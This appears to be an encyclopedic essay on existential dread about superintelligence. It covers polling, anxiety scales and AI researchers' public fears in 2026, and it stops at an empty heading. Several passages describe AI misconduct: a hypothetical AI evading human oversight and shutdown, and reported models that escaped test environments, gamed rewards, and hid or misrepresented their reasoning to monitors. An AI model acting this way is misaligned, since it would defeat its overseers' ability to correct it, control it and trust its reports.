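# Existential dread about superintelligence, compared with millenarian and nuclear fear

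## What people fear about superintelligence, and what counts as dread

Existential dread about superintelligence is a lasting feeling of apprehension that artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability may end humanity, and with it one's own future and purpose. Michelle Hutchinson (2026) describes her own experience of it in *Feelings about the end of the world*. She belongs to the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think AI could wipe out humanity within a decade or two. Hutchinson fears that her son might not reach adulthood, and she was in tears after reading a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go. Much of the time she ignores the prospect, but when she takes it in again she feels something like vertigo. A friend of hers compares this to crossing a very high glass bridge,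 where everything is normal until he looks down.

Hutchinson's considered view is that extinction would be bad because it could wipe out value across the universe for trillions of years, but her grief is about her son. She suggests that other people may be terrified of their own death, or angry that humanity would destroy itself for short-term profit. Some feel isolated because nobody around them takes the possibility seriously.

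### The argument for extinction

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans in essentially all intellectual domains. No such system existed in December 2026. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, such as people surviving but losing all say over what happens to them.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, review several ways in which AI might bring about a global catastrophe. People might fight more destructive wars with it, or use it to push biology and other sciences ahead faster than governments can manage the dangers. The route that leads most directly to extinction is loss of control. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

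1. Developers build an AI system that plans and reasons better than any person and can act on its own.
2. They fail to give it goals that fully match human ones. Many AI scientists regard this matching, which they call alignment, as a key challenge for the field.
3. Human oversight then stands in the way of the system's goals, because people could correct it or switch it off, and so it gets around them.
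4. It pursues its goals on a large scale, for instance by remaking the Earth's environment, and people die because nothing in those goals protects them.
5. Nobody can reverse the outcome. People cannot outplan the system to win back control, and an extinct species gets no second attempt.

Malice has no part in this. Indifference to human survival is enough.

Critics mostly object that the whole chain of reasoning concerns a machine nobody has built. The essay *Paranoia cognitive biases and catastrophic thought patterns* contrasts fear of superintelligence, which it says extrapolates from technological trends and lacks immediate physical evidence, with the Cold War, when nuclear catastrophe was a distinct possibility that governments had to manoeuvre around. Nathan Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) calls the prediction of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous".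 The two sides disagree partly about what should count as evidence. Someone who accepts that loss of control would be irreversible cannot wait for a demonstration, since the demonstration would be the catastrophe. To critics, this reasoning seems to justify fear of anything one can imagine.

Whether the argument is sound is a separate question from what it is like to fear its conclusion. People can be terrified of a danger or calm about it, whether or not it is real.

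The best-known public expression of the concern is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for making the prevention of extinction by AI "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, although their companies were building some of the most advanced systems. So did Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, who later told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing. Signing did not commit anyone to a particular probability or feeling.

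Public attention to the subject has risen and fallen since then. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described people who had moved on from talk of extinction and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. The systems kept improving, and as of December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading companies, which makes it easier to imagine AI building its own successors.

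None of this amounts to superintelligence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But some specialists have grown more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for a decade, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That article appeared in September, days after a resigning Anthropic researcher's warning spread online.

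### Believing, worrying, dreading, and being unwell

People who accept some version of the extinction argument differ greatly in how it affects them. Some only believe that a catastrophe is possible. Kaste interviewed one of them, the startup founder Jonathan Liu, for the American public radio story *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Liu hopes superintelligence will bring a utopia in which nobody has to work. He also sincerely believes it could kill everyone, yet he remains bullish about AI. Belief of this kind is common in the field. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent probability to extinction or an equally bad outcome. Those answers don't show how many of the researchers are distressed by the possibility.

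Worry adds recurring, uneasy thoughts about what might happen and what somebody could do about it, though a worried person can still set them aside. Ibrahim told Fortune that one question keeping her up at night was whether enough was being done to reduce the risks. "Up at night" is a stock phrase and poor evidence about her sleep, but she treats the danger as a problem to work on, which is typical of worry.

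Dread affects a person's life more deeply and changes how they see the future, including parts of it that have nothing to do with computers. One person Hutchinson spoke to finds ordinary decisions hard because it used to be clear what being a parent would involve at each stage of a child's life, and now it is not. Dread can be lasting without being constant, as long as the apprehension keeps coming back. Hutchinson says she often ignores the changes she expects and only occasionally takes them in. If that disqualified her, hardly anyone would qualify.

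People's actions are weaker evidence of dread than one might expect. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* recounts that Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, left because she was concerned that she might not be alive to graduate. That could be dread, or it could be a fairly calm decision by someone who thinks extinction is likely and would rather spend the remaining years on something else.

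A person is clinically impaired when distress is so excessive or persistent that it damages everyday functioning, which is roughly where clinicians begin to speak of a disorder. Most unease about AI is milder than that. In *'I think I have AI anxiety'*, Grant Blashki (2026) describes a patient who half-smiled when reporting the complaint and had a persistent sense of unease, but no panic attacks or anything Blashki would call clinical anxiety. An acquaintance of Hutchinson's came closer to impairment, with a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progress outran expectations, though a clinician would want to know more before calling it a disorder. Clinicians do now see the problem, and Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, call it a rising concern in pediatric psychology.

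A diagnosis of impairment describes how someone is coping and is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. A patient can be impaired even if a forecaster puts the risk at one in a thousand. Pollsters who ask whether people are "concerned" about extinction can't tell these conditions apart, because Liu, Ibrahim, Hutchinson and a patient in treatment could all truthfully answer yes.

### Fear, anxiety, dread and awe

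In everyday speech, people call nearly all of this "fear." Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for the response to a specific, immediate threat. Fear in this sense is brief and makes a person want to escape. Anxiety is a response to a vaguer threat further in the future. It lasts longer and tends to make people overcautious.

People who are only reading about AI can experience something close to fear in the narrow sense. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Brittany Shammas (2026) describes how Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's elementary school, scrolling through posts in which AI insiders warned of extinction, when she stopped abruptly on the pavement. Her body reacted as if to a threat in the street, but she had nothing to run from, and such a reaction cannot last long. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a June 2026 podcast episode on staying motivated, called fear an alarm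 for short bursts of drastic action, not a state to live in for months or years. Whatever Kinder felt an hour or a month later therefore needs another name.

Psychologists use "AI anxiety" as an umbrella term for distress about jobs, privacy, having to learn new tools, and extinction. Existential dread is one form of it. Like anxiety in general, it is long-lasting and directed at the future, but it has a definite object, the end of humanity. People also use the word "dread" for less specific feelings. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) reports that the therapist Mark Wilkes uses "techistential dread" for the vertigo of wondering whether a new advance will help or hurt. Somebody can feel that vertigo without ever imagining that everyone might die, so it fits better under the broader term AI anxiety. Still, Wilkes and Hutchinson both describe vertigo, and disorientation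 does seem to be part of much of what people report.

Dread is also an individual's feeling, distinct from the mood a whole society can share. Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" for the public temper that arises when people take for granted, for example, that human extinction is possible or that it could come soon. A person can absorb these assumptions and feel very little. But the assumptions make dread more likely, because someone who thinks humanity is indestructible has no reason to dread its extinction.

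Awe is the emotion people feel when they encounter something so vast that they must change their understanding to take it in. It can be delightful, and it can occur separately from dread. A mathematician may feel awe at a machine's proof without any apprehension, while a parent may feel only dread of the same machine. The two can also occur together, and psychologists have competing theories about why. When Hutchinson says that the idea of a century's changes in a single year sounds terrifying, much of the terror comes from the scale of the change.

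People have long dreaded the end of the world. Millenarianism is the expectation of an imminent and total transformation of the world, usually a catastrophe followed by a perfected order. Just Tech's *The AI apocalypse* describes stages of such prophecies, from tribulation to a last-minute rescue, that have secular and technological versions. Nuclear anxiety, the fear of nuclear war and its consequences, is the closest precedent for dreading that humanity will drive itself extinct with its own inventions.

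### Hard cases

A researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and still sleep well. People in the field use the slang term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A p(doom) of 20 percent is not unusual. Axios lists about 20 percent for Elon Musk, 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and 99.99 percent for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton says that anyone offering such numbers is "just giving you their gut feeling". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also thinks any figure is a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

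On this evidence, the researcher believes in the risk and perhaps worries about it, but does not dread it, which is a coherent position. Hutchinson points out that some people accept the risk only intellectually, since people struggle to take in what they have never experienced. A friend of hers who thinks doom very likely keeps calm by deliberately staying in the frame of "we will win". Temperament must also matter a good deal. Yoshua Bengio, as eminent as anyone in the field, said in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future, according to a newspaper column quoted in Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. He particularly worried that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen.

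The sound sleeper's calm may come from equanimity or from psychic numbing, a withdrawal of feeling and attention from a threat too large to take in. The two look much the same from outside. Knowing how the researcher reacts to having to think concretely about the year 2040 would help tell them apart.

A student might put p(doom) at 2 percent and still be unable to sleep. The low number does not show that the student has misjudged something or is really troubled by something else, though someone prone to anxiety could have settled on AI the way another person settles on illness. When the spouse of a friend of Hutchinson's received a diagnosis with a 1 percent chance of death, the news hit her hard, and few people would call that a mistake about arithmetic. Feeling depends much more on who would be lost and how vividly one can picture it than on whether the figure is 2 or 20 percent. If the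 student's apprehension is about humanity's end and has lasted, it is dread, whatever the p(doom). If the sleeplessness has gone on for months and the student is failing courses, it is probably impairment too. A bad week after an alarming article does not count as dread or impairment.

The last case is a person who expects to lose a job to AI and calls it the end of the world. Often this is a figure of speech for an ordinary and serious fear about money, but the fear can also be about a person's place and worth. Futurism's *AI Anxiety* reports that clients and readers have asked the psychologist Elaine Ryan "Where do I fit now?" and what they have to offer that AI does not. Ryan thinks AI stirs up old beliefs about not being good enough. In *The texture of AI dread*, the blogger michaellwy (2026) calls such anxiety "materially triggered and existentially experienced". It fits what the theologian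 Paul Tillich, writing before AI, described as anxiety about emptiness and meaninglessness, which he distinguished from anxiety about death.

So the distress may well be existential in Tillich's sense without being existential dread about superintelligence, because the person expects humanity to carry on. One way to tell is to ask what would bring relief. Secure work that felt worth doing would help someone who fears losing a livelihood or a place in the world, but it would not ease Hutchinson's fear about her son. The answer is less clear for someone who expects that no human will ever again have useful work or any influence over events. That person fears permanent disempowerment, which is an existential risk. If the fear persists from month to month, it may be the same dread as Hutchinson's, even though it began with worry about earning a living.

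## How common the fear is among the public

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer call extinction likely, and very few rank AI among the country's most important issues. Nobody knows how many live with existential dread, because pollsters usually ask what people think of AI, not how often they worry about extinction or how the worry affects their lives.

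### What pollsters asked

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults published on 30 September 2026. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent said they were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 percent.

Other pollsters got lower numbers with different questions. In a poll by the London firm Public First for the news outlet Politico, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In a poll for the magazine The Argument, only 27 percent of voters called extinction by AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). YouGov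 (2023) found that 43 percent were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race."

| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | How concerned they are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
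| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023, 1,989 US adults | How concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 18% very, 25% somewhat, 24% not very, 23% not at all |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction isn't likely. So the three 2026 results don't have to contradict one another, and quoting only one of them gives a one-sided picture.

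Some people who say they are "concerned" may mean that extinction is probable enough to worry about, and others only that it would be terrible if it happened. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to agree, and the poll offered no neutral answer, which many people choose when they can. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that 37 percent took the middle option when the Pew Research Center asked whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI. Roser reads Quinnipiac's 73 percent as the share who believe there is a risk, which seems about right and is a much weaker claim than that 73 percent are afraid.

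Some people may not have judged the risk of extinction separately from their general view of AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were about AI in general. 80 percent were concerned and 38 percent were *very* concerned, the same share that said so about human survival in the poll six months later. The match could be a coincidence, but it could also arise if people with a strongly negative view of AI chose the strongest answer to any question about it.

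A threat to human survival also doesn't have to come from superintelligence. When a Quinnipiac University Poll in September asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Both results can be true, since someone can worry about both dangers and still think people are the bigger one. But harming people falls far short of ending the species, and Michelle Hutchinson does not lie awake worrying about a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

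Attitudes to the speed of AI development are even weaker evidence of a fear of extinction, because people could think AI is developing too fast when their worry is unemployment, electricity bills or children's homework. AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

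### How far to trust the samples

Roser compared five American surveys of randomly selected people, because pollsters can only generalise to the public if their respondents resemble it. The pollsters either dialled random telephone numbers or recruited panel members mostly through randomly chosen addresses. Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos each surveyed 1,320 to 3,488 adults between March and October 2026. In all five surveys, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Pew found 52 percent more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. In 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, the ratio was about two to one.

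Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3 percent agreed. Opt-in polls are particularly unreliable for rare and extreme opinions, because a few careless or joking answers can multiply the apparent number of believers.

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and Public First conducted its survey for Politico online. Public First's finding that 17 percent thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity is the kind of result that calls for caution. Mass concern is harder to dismiss as an artefact of online polling, because Quinnipiac, which calls randomly generated telephone numbers, reports the highest figure of all.

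### The study in which most people disagreed

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found much less fear in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Most of their participants rejected "p(doom)" statements, such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world", and leaned towards optimistic ones.

Guingrich and Graziano collected their data in June 2023. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, they recruited 402 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and paid them $12 each. Participants were aged 18 to 65, and most were 25 to 44. A random half talked to one of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before answering questions, and the other half answered without talking to a chatbot first. Hedrih's headline is in the present tense, but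 the answers were almost three years old when it appeared in March 2026.

Timing explains part of the gap. Even in YouGov's poll of November 2023, slightly more people were unconcerned about AI ending the human race than concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. If moderates fall in between, overall concern on YouGov's question rose by perhaps 10 points, far less than the 30-point difference between its 2023 result and Quinnipiac's. Most of that difference must then come from wording and sampling, or from the warnings that filled the news in September 2026.

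The wording of the statements also matters. "I worry that AI will take over the world" combines a prediction with a feeling, and a person who lacks either can reject it. Jonathan Liu, the founder who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone and remains bullish, might well disagree with it. Agreeing with a p(doom) statement doesn't mean giving a probability, despite the name. But people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, so a majority that disagrees is quite good evidence that these 402 people were not, on the whole, living in fear of AI in June 2023.

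### Agreeing and feeling

Journalists often report agreement that something is a risk as if it were fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll in which Public First had asked people to rate a risk. People often rate the risk of a heart attack or an earthquake as significant without being terrified.

Some pollsters do ask about feelings, and the answers are milder:

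- In a survey of 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) let people tick as many words as they liked for how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent ticked "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical".
- Half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Anger had grown faster, from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent.
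- In Britain, King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". Forty-one percent did, but only 14 percent strongly.

These questions ask about feeling, which brings them closer to dread, but they don't ask what people are afraid of. An illustrator who expects AI to take her clients and a father who expects it to kill his children would both say they are afraid of AI. Pollsters have mostly asked about extinction and feeling separately. To measure dread, a poll would have to combine the two. It might ask how often in the past month the thought of AI ending humanity had upset someone, how long this had been going on, and whether it had changed any of their plans. I can't reliably estimate how many people would report such dread, but the share would surely be far below 73 percent.

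### What the average person thinks the odds are

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and the median was about 15 percent.

The same set of answers can support very different claims about what the typical person believes. Suppose nine Americans put the chance of doom at 0, 1, 1, 1, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 80 percent. The most common answer is 1, the median is 15 and the mean is 22. A reporter could give any of these as the typical American's estimate, though only one of the nine people said 15 and nobody said 22. Opinion is spread so widely that no single number describes it. It would be more useful to know how many people are near zero and how many are above, say, 25 percent.

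The larger numbers are also hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often say "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea. Someone who has never thought about the matter can therefore give a higher p(doom) than Geoffrey Hinton. Such answers raise the median and the mean, although they aren't really estimates.

### Questionnaires for AI anxiety

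Psychologists have tried to measure feelings about AI more carefully than pollsters can with one question. They ask people how strongly they agree with each of many statements, then check statistically which answers rise and fall together. The statements behind those answers form a component of the scale. This grouping shows that the statements measure something consistently, but what they measure depends on what they say.

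The best-known instrument is Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's AI Anxiety Scale, which has 21 items and four components: having to learn about AI, losing jobs to it, fear of humanlike machines, and "sociotechnical blindness". Critics of AI alarm coined the last term because they thought people feared autonomous machines only when they overlooked the humans running them. The items in that component cover AI getting out of control, misuse and malfunction. Somebody who dreads superintelligence would probably score high on those items, but so would somebody worried about self-driving car crashes. A nurse who is nervous about new software can have a higher total score than someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because learning and jobs make up so much of the scale.

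Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang list eight dimensions of AI anxiety: existential risk, privacy, bias, job replacement, learning, ethics, artificial consciousness and lack of transparency. The existential risk dimension is the part of the literature closest to existential dread, provided that researchers report it separately. If they add up all eight, fear of extinction makes up only a small share of the total and can't be distinguished from the other anxieties.

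Short scales have the same problem. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues' measure of attitudes to AI has five items, and three of them, "I fear artificial intelligence", "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" and "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses", form its fear component. People rate their agreement with each from 0 to 10. Someone who answers 10, 0 and 10 gets the same fear score as someone who answers 10, 10 and 0, although only the second expects AI to destroy humankind. The last two items are also predictions, which people can agree with without being afraid.

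### The Saudi study

A survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia seems to have found existential anxiety about AI in almost all of them. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) reported fear of death in 96 percent of respondents, anxiety about meaninglessness in 92.7 percent, and a sense of emptiness in 79 percent. The categories come from Tillich.

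The items about death are about death in general, so the figure of 96 percent does not show that AI has made nearly everybody afraid of dying. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence can agree with such an item as readily as Hutchinson can. People have always feared death, and the same questionnaire might have produced 96 percent in 1990.

Most participants in this survey about AI reported existential anxieties, but the study can't show how much of that anxiety, if any, comes from AI, because it had nothing to compare the result with. The researchers could have asked a second group the same questions without mentioning AI, or randomly assigned people to read about either superintelligence or gardening and compared their answers. If 96 percent of one group and 94 percent of the other feared death, AI would account for at most a couple of points. More simply, they could have asked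 whether people feared dying *because of AI*.

A larger sample would not help, because with 300 randomly chosen people the margin of error around 96 percent is only about two points either way. The result is also of little use, because a measure that counts nearly everyone as afraid can't distinguish the few whose fear has taken over their lives.

### Who fears more

Personality makes some difference to how people see AI. In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who were lonelier or more neurotic (prone to unpleasant emotions) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People who were agreeable, socially confident or at ease with technology had more favourable views. Hedrih gives the direction of these links but not their strength. Some link with neuroticism is almost inevitable, because several of the statements begin with "I worry" and neurotic people worry more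 about most things. These links do not mean that lonely or neurotic people are wrong about AI.

Demographics predict little about how much a person worries about AI. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, measured people's concern about 16 possible problems with AI and found that demographics explained 8 percent of the variation in their scores. Guessing a stranger's score from demographics would reduce the typical error by only about 4 percent compared with guessing the average. Only being a woman and being spiritual had effects worth mentioning, and both were very modest. This is weak evidence that religious people in particular fear AI, partly because a regular churchgoer may not think of herself as spiritual and a spiritual person may have no religion. The scores also cover worry about AI overall, with extinction as only one part.

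Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, but more recent polls show a clear partisan divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans surveyed between 18 and 21 September 2026 called the risks of AI very serious. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The divide is narrower on extinction. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

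This divide is new. In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, and in late 2024 Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. Voters often adopt the views of politicians they trust on unfamiliar subjects, and President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction. That would explain why liberals became more concerned and conservatives didn't, though distrust of AI companies could have had a similar effect.

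People who use AI are not reliably less afraid of it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 37 percent of people who never used AI tools had at least some concern about AI ending humanity, compared with 63 percent of those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 69 percent of non-users and 70 percent of users, which counts against the idea that users are more anxious about everything. The poll can't show which of several other explanations is right. Frequent users may be younger, or they may find the argument for extinction easier to believe because they see what the systems can do. People who follow AI closely may also both use it more and read more warnings about it.

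According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), people under 30 in the AP-NORC survey were more worried than those over 60. This may be partly because young people have more years to lose, but the question was about the pace of AI development.

The United States is not typical of the world. Gallup polled 37 countries and found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). These are feelings about AI in general, and a country can worry a great deal about jobs without worrying much about extinction. Still, anyone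 who considers dread of superintelligence a universal human response to clever machines has to explain why feelings about AI are mostly positive in so many countries.

### Why so few people put it first

AI has low salience, meaning that few people rank it among the most important problems. In The Argument's poll from the early summer of 2026, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, although 27 percent thought it likely to drive humanity extinct. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. This group made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely.

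The 2 percent figure doesn't measure how many people feel dread, since Hutchinson might well tell a pollster that her top issues are health care and war, and an engineer could name AI because of jobs. But if a quarter of the electorate vividly felt that everyone they love was going to die of a particular cause, one would expect more of them to mention it when asked about politics.

People who worry about extinction tend to worry more about other things. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 percent about privacy. This may be because most people have already come across a false story online or had their data stolen.

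Jain thinks salience is low because the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see the effects of AI in their own lives. Once that changes, opinion could shift quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a leading issue.

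The warnings of September 2026 came after that poll and may have raised AI's rank. The AP-NORC survey from later that month doesn't show whether they did, because respondents rated aims for AI policy one at a time and didn't have to choose between them. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly as many rated protecting workers that highly. AI did come up in major races before the November midterm elections, but Ortutay and Sanders mention data centres as the prominent issue there, and voters can object to data centres because of noise or electricity bills.

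Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up *The Terminator*, in which the robots "came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was losing his job, and he could picture driverless trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He said of AI's direction, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That suggests a reason for low salience besides Jain's. Voters may leave extinction off their list of political issues because they can't see what they or any politician could do about it.

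## Fear among the people who build AI

In September 2026, several of the people who build AI said publicly that they were afraid of it. Unlike Ron Theusch, they have a say over where it is heading. Earlier surveys had suggested that the profession was calmer, partly because they reached different people and asked different questions.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data, for four months there and at OpenAI before that. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob*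 (2026) that they had 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. On the BBC that Sunday, he repeated that staff still at Anthropic were frightened. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he also saw "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term unless development slows soon.

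Coxon's own fear seems to have come on gradually. In October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, writes that the job at first felt to Coxon like any other mathematical research, and that he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the time he left, he thought he might be afraid of what the next round of models would probably be able to do, or at least of the generation after. He feared that humans could lose control of AI research once models no longer needed people to supply the ideas.

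Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that when Coxon resigned he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The incidents he pointed to were already public. That summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. His warning is a forecast by somebody close to the work, and its reliability depends on his judgement about where the work is going.

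### What colleagues and critics replied

Within a day, current employees of the companies agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

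*The AI Apocalypse?* (Team Zeteo, 2026) collected more of the replies. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his day job had been thinking about how to stop it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no probability for literal extinction but called the pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic assured a sceptic that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Geoffrey Hinton, who works for none of these companies, told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

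Coxon said that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone and that they are afraid. The replies support the claim about belief more strongly than the one about fear. Hubinger gave a probability, which someone could do without being afraid. Thomas plainly described a feeling, and Wolfe came close to describing one. None of them said how often they had the feeling or how it affected their lives, so even Thomas's reply doesn't establish dread.

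According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but then published a plan for the company to keep building. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew as heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

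Some critics attacked the prediction, as Nathan Hamiel does when he calls imminent extinction preposterous. Team Zeteo accepted the warning but attacked the people giving it, asking why they had kept quiet for so long and whether it wasn't Hubinger's job to come up with the missing plan. These are fair questions about responsibility, but a person can be frightened of something and still work on it, for the salary or in the hope of making it safer.

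The unease continued into late November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Their concerns included models trained by trial and error that cheated to earn rewards, and the most advanced models, which sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

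Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but people who talk to reporters are rarely typical of their workplace. An engineer can also think a model is unfit for release without expecting it or its successors to end humanity.

### Stress and burnout

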